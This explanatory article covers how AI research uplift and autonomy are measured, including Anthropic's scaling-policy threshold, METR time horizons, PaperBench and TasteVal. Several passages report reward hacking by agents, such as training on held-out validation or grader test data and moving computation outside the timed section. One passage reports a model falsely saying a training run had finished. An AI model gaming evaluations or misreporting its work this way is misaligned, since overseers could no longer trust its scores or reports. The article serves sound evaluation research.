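# Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers and whether it can do research alone

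## Two measurements of AI in research and the thresholds they serve

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems, including their safety and security. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now give part of this work to their own models, which could start a loop in which better models speed up the development of even better ones. Two quantities help show how far such a loop has progressed. Uplift is how much more people achieve in an hour with AI. Autonomy is how much research an AI system completes without human help. Developers publish evidence on both, outside evaluators examine it, and Anthropic has tied part of its safety policy to the results.

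### What research work consists of

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides research into deciding which ideas to pursue, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. This roughly follows a taxonomy that Owen drew up in 2024 for the research group Epoch AI. The design stage includes writing code and assembling datasets. Most of the evidence about AI concerns that work, so it is more useful to treat it as a separate building stage. After analyzing the results, researchers share their findings with colleagues, who decide what to try next.

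AI's share of the work varies considerably by stage. For deciding, Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment from 2025 in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Choosing between two written ideas is a much narrower task than deciding what a laboratory should do next year. Building has changed most because of coding agents, programs in which a model writes code, runs it and corrects it over many steps. In early 2026, Google said AI generated 50% of its new code. Running a small experiment may only require starting a program, but a large training run uses many machines, and staff watch it for signs of failure and intervene using rules of thumb. As of March 2026, Chan and colleagues had found little data on how well AI did this. In analysis, AI systems draw charts and look for patterns across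 runs. They also draft summaries and write-ups, though Chan and colleagues do not treat communication as a separate stage.

Agents were doing more six months later, when OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It means a system that can take on a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would take a skilled researcher several days, while people direct the work. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents all day, often several at once. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Their work has therefore shifted towards making decisions, and probably towards checking as well, as Chan and colleagues had anticipated, and it is still changing. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported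 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the nonprofit evaluator METR, that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

### Autonomy, uplift and the missing comparison

Autonomous research capability, or autonomy, is what an AI system can complete in research without human help beyond the initial instructions. It depends on both the system and the task. To measure it, an evaluator fixes the task, tools, computing budget and scoring rule, then runs the system several times and calculates its success rate. The main advantage of this procedure is that the evaluator can observe all of it. However, the results generalize poorly. A high success rate at repairing code is weak evidence about a system's ability to choose a research direction, and the benchmarks that existed when Chan and colleagues wrote dealt mainly with software engineering.

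Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI assistance raises what a researcher achieves in a given time, compared with the same researcher without AI:

uplift = output per hour with AI ÷ output per hour without AI

An observer can record the top half of this fraction, but the bottom half is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without AI. Nobody can observe it directly, because the same person cannot do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Every uplift study therefore has to use a stand-in, such as a random selection of tasks that people do without AI, a period before the tools arrived, or the researchers' own guess, and the uplift figure is only as credible as that stand-in.

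The definition also leaves open whether the comparison is with no AI or with an earlier model. Suppose last year's model made a team 1.5 times as productive as it would be with no AI, and this year's model makes it 1.8 times as productive. The uplift over no AI is 1.8x, while the uplift over the previous model is 1.8 ÷ 1.5, or 1.2x. Both are correct, but a reader who sees only "1.2x" in an announcement could badly underestimate how much the team now depends on AI. "Output" is also ambiguous, because people take up different work once they have AI. The time saved on their old tasks, the time saved on their new ones, and the gain in the value of what they produce can all differ.

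Autonomy is therefore a property of a system on a particular task, whereas uplift is a property of a group of people at a particular time, with their projects, habits and trust in the tool. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows how directly benchmark scores translate into productivity when people use a tool amid the frictions of a real workplace.

### Turning completion times into factors

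Trials of AI assistance often report how much longer or shorter a task took with AI. Uplift is the time without AI divided by the time with it, so if AI changes completion time by a fraction c (positive for longer, negative for shorter), uplift is 1 ÷ (1 + c).

| Completion time with AI | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 19% longer | 1 ÷ 1.19 | 0.84x |
| Unchanged | 1 ÷ 1.00 | 1.00x |
| 18% shorter | 1 ÷ 0.82 | 1.22x |
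| 50% shorter | 1 ÷ 0.50 | 2.00x |
| 80% shorter | 1 ÷ 0.20 | 5.00x |
| 90% shorter | 1 ÷ 0.10 | 10.00x |

A factor below 1 means that people got less done with AI. At the bottom of the table, small changes in time saved produce large changes in uplift, so going from 80% to 90% less time doubles the uplift. A phrase like "20% faster" is ambiguous, since it could mean 20% less time, which is 1.25x, or 20% more output, which is 1.20x. The conversion assumes that the finished work is equally good with and without AI.

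The overall uplift across several tasks is the total hours without AI divided by the total hours with AI, not the average of the tasks' separate factors. If AI cuts one ten-hour task to two hours and leaves another at ten, the factors are 5x and 1x, which average 3x. But the total time falls from 20 hours to 12, an uplift of 1.67x.

### Two invented teams

An agent can score well on autonomy but poorly on uplift. Suppose a team that maintains the code for training models has an agent that completes 80% of the team's self-contained two-hour coding tasks without help, a strong result for autonomy. The researchers still check everything, because a silent error in training code can ruin a week-long run. For each task, a researcher spends 30 minutes writing instructions and 90 minutes checking. One task in five comes back wrong and takes a further two hours to do by hand, which adds an average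 of 24 minutes per task. The total is 144 minutes of human time for work that used to take 120, so uplift is 0.83x. If better automatic tests then cut the checking to 30 minutes, the total falls to 84 minutes and uplift rises to 1.43x, though the agent's autonomy hasn't changed.

A team might spend eight hours of labor on each experiment, including five finding out why runs failed. A tool that reads the logs and ranks the likely causes could cut those five hours to one. Each experiment would then take four hours of labor, so uplift would be 2x. But if the tool can't edit files or start runs, its success rate at carrying out experiments alone would be zero.

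An evaluator who tested only for autonomy would worry about the first team's agent but approve the second team's tool. One who measured only uplift would worry about the tool but approve the agent, and would have no warning of the jump that comes when checking takes less work.

### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, combines both concerns in a single threshold. The threshold covers AI that could automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI R&D, because it expects AI to be relatively strong there and finds the field easier to assess than others, and because faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers in the policy sooner.

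Under version 3.1 of the policy, in effect from April 2, 2026, either of two conditions was enough to cross the threshold:

- Anthropic's models could fully substitute for its entire set of research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of competitive.
- The pace of AI progress had undergone "dramatic acceleration", for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI R&D.

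The substitution condition is the extreme case of autonomy, in which a model can do the work of the whole staff at once, at every stage of research, including making decisions. The cost clause excludes a model that could do all this work only at an absurdly high price.

Acceleration has a more elaborate definition. To meet it, Anthropic had to observe or expect progress in its models' overall capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. It also had to be plausible that automation accounted for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, and that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling means two years of baseline progress in one. Anthropic's example starts from a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient,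 a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years compound to 9 × 9, so one year at double the pace would bring a scaleup of about 81-fold.

Uplift is part of the evidence for this condition but is not the same thing, because a staff that is twice as productive may not make twice as much progress. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its version history that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 ruled out that reading.

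The substitution test alone could miss a model that greatly speeds up researchers but is far from replacing them. In its May review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR agreed that the risk from the models in question was very low, but did not think the report's evidence was adequate to establish this. The objection seems right, since a laboratory with fifty tools like the log-reading tool above could move much faster even if every one of them failed every autonomy test.

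### What changed in July 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8. The substitution condition is unchanged since version 3.1, but the acceleration condition is stricter in two ways. Progress must now be double the fastest extended rate that Anthropic has observed without significant AI contributions, over at least three generations of models, as well as double the rate it would expect without them. Continuation of the trend must also seem "likely to lead" to greater acceleration, whereas the earlier version required only that it "could".

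The added comparison can change whether a developer reaches the threshold. Suppose its models have improved by ten points a year on some index of capability. This year they improve by ten points again, but without AI they would have improved by only five, because good ideas have become harder to find. Progress is then twice what it would have been without AI, but no faster than in previous years. This would have satisfied the doubling test in version 3.1, which required only the first comparison, but it does not satisfy version 3.4, which requires both. Anthropic explained in its changelog that it wants to detect the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI-driven progress accelerates further progress, and that a steady overall pace could be a strong argument for expecting that pace to continue. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

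The amendment also makes the claim easier to judge. A company can look up the historical rate, although it must still argue about which years were free of significant help from AI. The expected rate without AI is a counterfactual, so the company can only estimate it.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. These include ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, and systematic tests of how its models behave. Anthropic describes the roadmap's contents as public goals rather than hard commitments. The requirement for outside review is firmer. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging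 the risk, at least one outside reviewer must examine the fuller version.

### Two halves, two answers

During 2026, the answers to the two halves of the threshold diverged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The model's capabilities had risen faster than the previous trend, and Anthropic attributed the excess to causes other than AI-accelerated research. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 stated in a single sentence that the model remained well below the company's human researchers and engineers and that its effect on the speed of internal research was in line with current trends.

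Outsiders were less sure about the second judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards "not yet" for July 15.

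Five days later Anthropic stated, in an amendment to its share prospectus that Zinner quotes, that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress, which the policy allows with the words "observe or expect". In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the amendment, the company judged with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold and did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's trajectory. However, the claim in the amendment is hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or give the size or date of the acceleration it expects from them.

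## Testing whether AI can do research tasks without help

The substitution condition in Anthropic's policy requires that a model be able to replace a company's entire research staff. Nobody can test this directly, so evaluators give the model separate research tasks and compare its results with people's results on the same tasks. The value of this comparison depends on several design decisions, some of which can reverse the result.

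### Building the test

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, is a good example of the method. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes it as seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, most of which have a scoring function that measures progress exactly. One problem is to repair a model's embedding, the layer that turns words into numbers. Another is to run small experiments on scaling laws, which relate the size of a model and its training data to its performance.

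Choosing the tasks takes the most care. They have to resemble real research, but a person must also be able to make good progress on them within days, so that there is a human result to compare with the model's. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, estimate that they spent an average of 30 hours designing and building each of their eight tasks, and both people and AI systems tried to break the tasks before they were used. Jaffe and Sherburn also wanted scores that could rise far above expert level. Without that room, a test soon reaches saturation, where models score so high that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them or rule anything out. This has already happened to Anthropic's own task suite.

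An agent that runs for a week can beat one that runs for an hour by trying more things, so the evaluator fixes the time, computing power and tools. TasteVal allows 40 hours of computation on one Nvidia H100 chip, within 120 hours of elapsed time. The limits can also affect whether agents or humans do better. On RE-Bench, agents outperformed human experts under short time limits, but the experts did better when both had more time.

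The human results, or baselines, come from people the evaluator pays to attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its contractors are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers because they don't know the project beforehand. It thinks their times probably overstate the time an expert would need. A slower baseline makes the model look better, so readers need to know who the humans were.

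The scorer is usually a program. It should measure the result on data the agent has never seen, because an agent that can see its score will tune its work to that score. TasteVal shows the agent its score on one set of examples and computes the final score on a hidden set.

A model's results vary from one attempt to the next, so METR does six independent runs on each task, about 1,000 in all. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repetition removes only part of the uncertainty, because more runs add little information about a task that the model always passes or always fails. A precise estimate therefore needs more tasks, which are more expensive than extra runs.

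Finally, people have to read the transcripts. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs in which the agent may have obtained its score illegitimately. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores. Staff also check that the agent had enough tokens, the word fragments that models process, because an agent that runs out may fail a task it could otherwise do. The runs should take about a day, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

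### Grading a replicated paper

A scoring function works when a task has a single number to improve, but much research has no such number. OpenAI's PaperBench tests agents on something closer to a complete project. The agent receives a machine-learning paper and must reproduce its empirical results from scratch, without looking at the original code. Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference, each of which would take a human expert at least several days to reproduce.

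Each of the 20 papers has a rubric, written with one of the paper's original authors. The rubric is a tree of requirements. The root is the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions, each branch covers one contribution, and the branches divide until they reach requirements that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. Together, the rubrics contain 8,316 of these final requirements, called leaves. The grader marks each leaf pass or fail, and each higher node's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. For example, if an agent scores 60% on a contribution with weight 3 and 20% on the only other contribution, with weight 1, its total is (3 × 60 + 1 × 20) ÷ 4, or 50%.

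An agent can score 50% without reproducing half the findings, because some leaves require only that the code looks correct, others that it ran, and others that the results match the paper. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on a variant that graded only the code, but 24.4% on the full test with the same agent software. For the full test, the evaluators copy the agent's work to a fresh machine and run it again, so they can tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

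Grading one attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used another OpenAI model, o3-mini, as the judge, at about $66 per attempt. They checked it against human grades on attempts at five papers. Its F1 score, which penalizes both wrongly passed and wrongly failed leaves, was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marking. This is good enough for comparing models whose scores are far apart, but the judge's errors could change the ranking of two models with close scores.

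In April 2025 the best agent in the main experiment, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were pursuing PhDs in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 led early on, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about 24 hours, the same crossover as on RE-Bench. A one-hour test would have ranked o1 above the experts, so claims of expert-level performance are hard to interpret without the time budget.

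Those scores are now out of date. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100% of its attempts on four RE-Bench tasks, up from between 0% and 50% for its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier. Newer models also make better use of long computing times. Jaffe and Sherburn found that GPT-5 was still improving its solution after 30 of the 40 hours of computation in 21% of its runs, compared with 43% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

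### The time horizon

A score of 21% on PaperBench has no natural unit, so readers can't compare it with a score on RE-Bench. METR's time horizon instead expresses results from many tasks as a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

To calculate it, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In a March analysis of the method, METR (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to this one:

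success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Each task in a group of similar tasks gets less weight, so twenty variations on one problem do not dominate the result.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. These rates lie equally far above and below 50%, so the horizon is halfway between 1 and 16 hours. But the curve uses the logarithm of time, on which equal steps are equal multiples. Going from 1 to 4 hours is a fourfold step, and so is going from 4 to 16, so the halfway point is 4 hours. The odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16, while task length rises by the same factor, so β is 1. The whole curve follows:

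| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

This model has a 50% horizon of four hours but an 80% horizon of only one hour. The 80% figure would matter more to someone deciding whether to delegate work without checking it. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%.

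The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do any four hours of a researcher's work.

### Current estimates and their uncertainty

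The newest estimates come from Kinniment and colleagues' November 20 update. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

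Such a figure makes the level look much more certain than it is. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite at the time had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the model passed so many that few were left to measure its limits. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update extends the range with tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

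Estimates of how long tasks take people are rough. METR calculated in March that 80% of its estimates fell within a factor of four of the true task length, and 80% of single timed attempts within a factor of three. In the worked example, if the 16-hour tasks really took people eight hours, the same successes and failures would give a horizon of 2.8 hours instead of four. METR also averages only successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

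Better results can lower a model's measured time horizon. When METR changed its data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The original estimate was higher because occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, extending it too far into the long tasks. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks barely get harder for AI between about two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

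The trend is more robust than the level, but it still depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% when ErnestScribbler varied the human times. After METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A forecast that depends on the recent rate should allow for an error of at least that size.

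### Choosing experiments

A long time horizon is mainly evidence of skill at engineering. TasteVal tests an earlier part of research: choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn separated these skills from coding by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results.

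In an example task that they published but did not use, the researcher has to select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well the model predicts new text in all nine languages.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same budgets and coding agent as the models. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but they were paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading beforehand. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. This baseline is demanding, though it reflects the best of about three people per task rather than the best in the field.

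The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is 2x if an expert needs 40 hours of computation to reach a score that the model reaches in 20. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3x, so it typically needed about 17 hours to match an expert's 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15x to 4.37x because there were only eight tasks and results differed enormously between them. This is fairly good evidence that the model beat these experts, but weak evidence that it was twice as efficient. The model's average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

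Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts, however, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Diminishing returns probably explain the difference. Late in a project, many hours of computation may produce only a small improvement, so a model that works slightly better can save a lot of time. The three-month figure measures efficiency, not the quality of what the models find.

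The experiments were mostly conventional. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the result shows only that this kind of task rarely calls for invention, not that people are more inventive. People had a clearer advantage in judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs and then ignored any gain smaller than that variation, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

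TasteVal sets the problem in advance, so it doesn't test whether a model can decide which problems are worth solving. Rediscovery tests have the same limit. In an external test, Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five unpublished research insights. Using unpublished insights makes memorization unlikely, but the tester already knew there was something to find. The sample is also very small. If each insight counts as an independent trial, four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate from 28% to 99%.

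### What distorts the scores

Contamination occurs when a model has seen a task or its solution during training. The original code for almost all the papers in PaperBench is online. Starace and colleagues barred agents from visiting those pages and disqualified 10 of 646 runs for doing so, but this rule can't stop a model from using code it has already memorized. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret, which protects the test from contamination but prevents outsiders from inspecting it.

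An evaluator can look for contamination by comparing a model's results on public and private tasks, though the answer may be ambiguous. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of METR's suite, changed most models' time horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of that drop came from the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is good at this type of optimization problem. With only five such tasks in the suite, it can be hard to tell a real strength from contamination.

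Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. In PaperBench, many agents stopped early, so Starace and colleagues tried a scaffold that prevented this and instructed the agent to work step by step. Under it, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, reversing their ranking. TasteVal's unusual division of labor seems to have done less harm. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.84x when it worked through the coding agent and 0.80x when it did everything itself, a difference well within the margin of error. A poor scaffold generally makes a model look weaker than it is, which is the more dangerous error when a developer wants to show that a capability is absent.

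Agents can also get a high score by breaking the task's rules, which researchers call reward hacking. In TasteVal, the most common violation was training on the data meant for checking progress. An auditing agent based on Opus 5.5 examined every run, and Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed each case it flagged. It flagged none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Jaffe and Sherburn credit this partly to careful prompts and task design, so reward hacking may be more common in other tests. People checked only the flagged cases, so scores from violations that the auditor missed would still count as valid.

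Evaluations handle invalid scores differently. PaperBench gives the run a zero, whereas TasteVal uses the best remaining valid submission. A zero is reasonable for judging whether the agent can be trusted with the work, but it may understate what the agent could have achieved honestly. Reporting both scores lets readers assess both trustworthiness and ability.

The hardest distortion to remove is the preference for tasks that are easy to verify. Developers train models most effectively on problems that a program can check, and evaluators choose similar problems because they are easy to score. To test the effect, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of their tasks, and the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12x to 0.54x. With so few tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the scores visible, so the lower figure probably understates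 how the model would compare with people under equal conditions.

METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Such tasks are hard to score because people also disagree about the answers. Anthropic's TASTE test contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, the model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time.

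Work inside companies is less tidy than any of these tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at an 80% success rate with figures from real research work. The horizons Naam extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which infers horizons from a general index of capability, and part from differences in how the companies define tasks and success.

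## Judging autonomy from real work once models pass the tests

Anthropic built its suite of automated research tasks to rule out that a model could replace research scientists. A model that could replace them would also be able to do simpler things, such as making a slow program run faster, so failing at those is enough to show that it can't. Passing shows very little, because the model may still lack other skills the job requires. A test of this kind therefore can't rule out the larger ability once models pass it, even if it still measures the same skill as accurately as before.

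### How Anthropic's tests expired

Anthropic translates scores on many of these tasks into hours of human work. In the kernel task, the model speeds up a small program that runs on an AI chip. A 4x speedup counts as one hour of human work, 200x as eight hours and 300x as 40 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached 399x. The scale stops at 40 hours, so this score doesn't show whether the model could do a week of expert work or a month.

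| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Highest threshold, in human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel speedup | 190x | 399x | 300x = 40 hours |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | under 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speedup of language-model training | 34x | 52x | over 4x = 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot, score | 21.0 | 30.9 | over 12 = 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 66% | 77% | 90% = 40 hours |

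Anthropic stated that the suite "no longer provides evidence that capabilities are short of the thresholds of interest". The compiler task is an exception, since 77% is well below the 40-hour mark. Anthropic did not argue that this one failure rules out the larger ability. That argument would hold only if the skill were indispensable, and a model could probably speed up AI research a great deal without writing a near-perfect compiler.

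An evaluator using a poor scaffold could have concluded that Opus 4.6 lacked a skill it already had. On the kernel task, the model reached a 190x speedup with the standard scaffold, short of the eight-hour mark, but 427x with an experimental one, well past the 40-hour mark.

Cheating is a less dangerous source of error here, because it makes a model look more capable than it is. Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tasks. It moved computation out of the part of a program that the grader was timing, and trained a forecasting model on the grader's test data. Anthropic excluded the affected runs, and people checked the best-scoring ones. If the company had missed the cheating, it might have retired a useful test too early, but would not have cleared a dangerous model.

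### What Anthropic used instead

Instead of the suite, Anthropic relied on evidence from its own use of the model, including a survey, a collection of failures and one executive's judgment. The company acknowledged that its assessments increasingly depend on subjective judgment.

For the survey, 18 people considered whether Mythos Preview could take the place of an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could. Four thought it had a 50% chance of qualifying after three months of improvements to its scaffold. The weaknesses they reported included managing a week of ambiguous work, understanding the organization's priorities, research taste and verification. (Anthropic asked separately how much more productive the model made its staff, which is evidence about uplift.)

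The survey uses the same rule-out reasoning but relies on people's opinions instead of the program. If a model can't replace the most junior researcher, it can't replace the whole staff. Outsiders can check very little of the survey. Anthropic did not say how it chose the 18 respondents, and even if they were a random sample, one yes in 18 would be compatible with anything from under 1% to 27% of staff holding that view. The company suspects that the numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as they did for the previous model, but it did not do so this time. That was arguably the better choice, because although a follow-up may clear up misunderstandings, questioning only the people who said yes can only lower the count.

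The failures are easier to examine. Anthropic searched internal reports of problems, using Claude to find and summarize examples and people to vet them, and published three:

- While writing a technical tutorial, the model made four separate factual errors that the user caught, some of them after the user had asked it to check its facts. It also reported that a training run had finished, having mistaken the target for the progress so far.
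- Asked whether Anthropic's own programming interface accepts two user messages in a row, it gave two confident and contradictory explanations. When the user told it to test the question, a single request settled it.
- After optimizing a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best.

A reader can judge whether these are serious errors, and a developer could repeat the test in the second case. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell how common such errors are, because the company selected the sessions for their failures and didn't give the total number of sessions. Human researchers also make mistakes like these, and Anthropic published no comparable collection of theirs. Its claim that several full-time staff had been working on these problems for months is more informative, because it makes it less likely that a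 better prompt would fix them, but outsiders can't check that either.

Outside testers who had Mythos Preview rediscover unpublished research insights noted that it judged its own ideas poorly, tested hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic's staff reported similar weaknesses. The testers had limited time for their experiments, so the model might have done better with more time.

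Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who makes the final determination. After talking to employees and observing their work, the officer concluded that the model did not seem close to being able to substitute for researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic called this an informed decision whose basis is "inherently difficult" to make legible, since the model does so well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a test. That may well be true, but outsiders can check only the officer's record, which builds up only after the decisions have been made.

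The way Anthropic checked its employees' claims about Mythos Preview is worth copying. In the first weeks of internal use, employees made several claims that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each one and found a real contribution that was smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it investigated only positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that people had overlooked. Still, a developer could publish a list of such claims with the evidence for each, and outsiders could then judge for themselves whether the model deserved the credit.

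### The determinations since then

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about substitution in later system cards. In July, it described Claude Opus 5 as not close to substituting for its research staff. In September, it described Claude Opus 5.5 as "far from" doing so, although the model's research capabilities were at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also said its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. These descriptions aren't tied to a scale, so a reader can't tell whether the gap had narrowed by November, when Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem close.

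Anthropic described the external testing of Opus 5.5 as consistent with its determination. In a preliminary evaluation, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. The evaluation is a useful check for obvious abilities that Anthropic had missed, but two weeks of outside testing can't confirm what the model does inside the company.

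The public dispute is about the other half of the threshold, acceleration, and does not depend on whether the model could replace anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejects Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had already concluded from the same METR report that Anthropic had crossed the acceleration threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that investigation, for which colleagues had deep access to Anthropic over several months. Checking a judgment like the officer's probably requires that kind of access.

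### Counting what agents complete

OpenAI has tried to measure autonomy in real work using the thousands of tasks its researchers give coding agents. An AI agent acting as a classifier estimates whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI then groups the tasks by how long a person would probably need for them. Unlike benchmarks, this measure uses tasks from real work, and it should be slow to saturate because researchers can keep delegating harder work.

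In September, OpenAI reported that success rates had generally risen from January to July in several of these groups. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had involved at least one human intervention. Success rates therefore overstate how often agents succeed alone. If agents complete 60 of 100 tasks and need help with 33 of those 60, the success rate is 60% but the unaided success rate is 27%.

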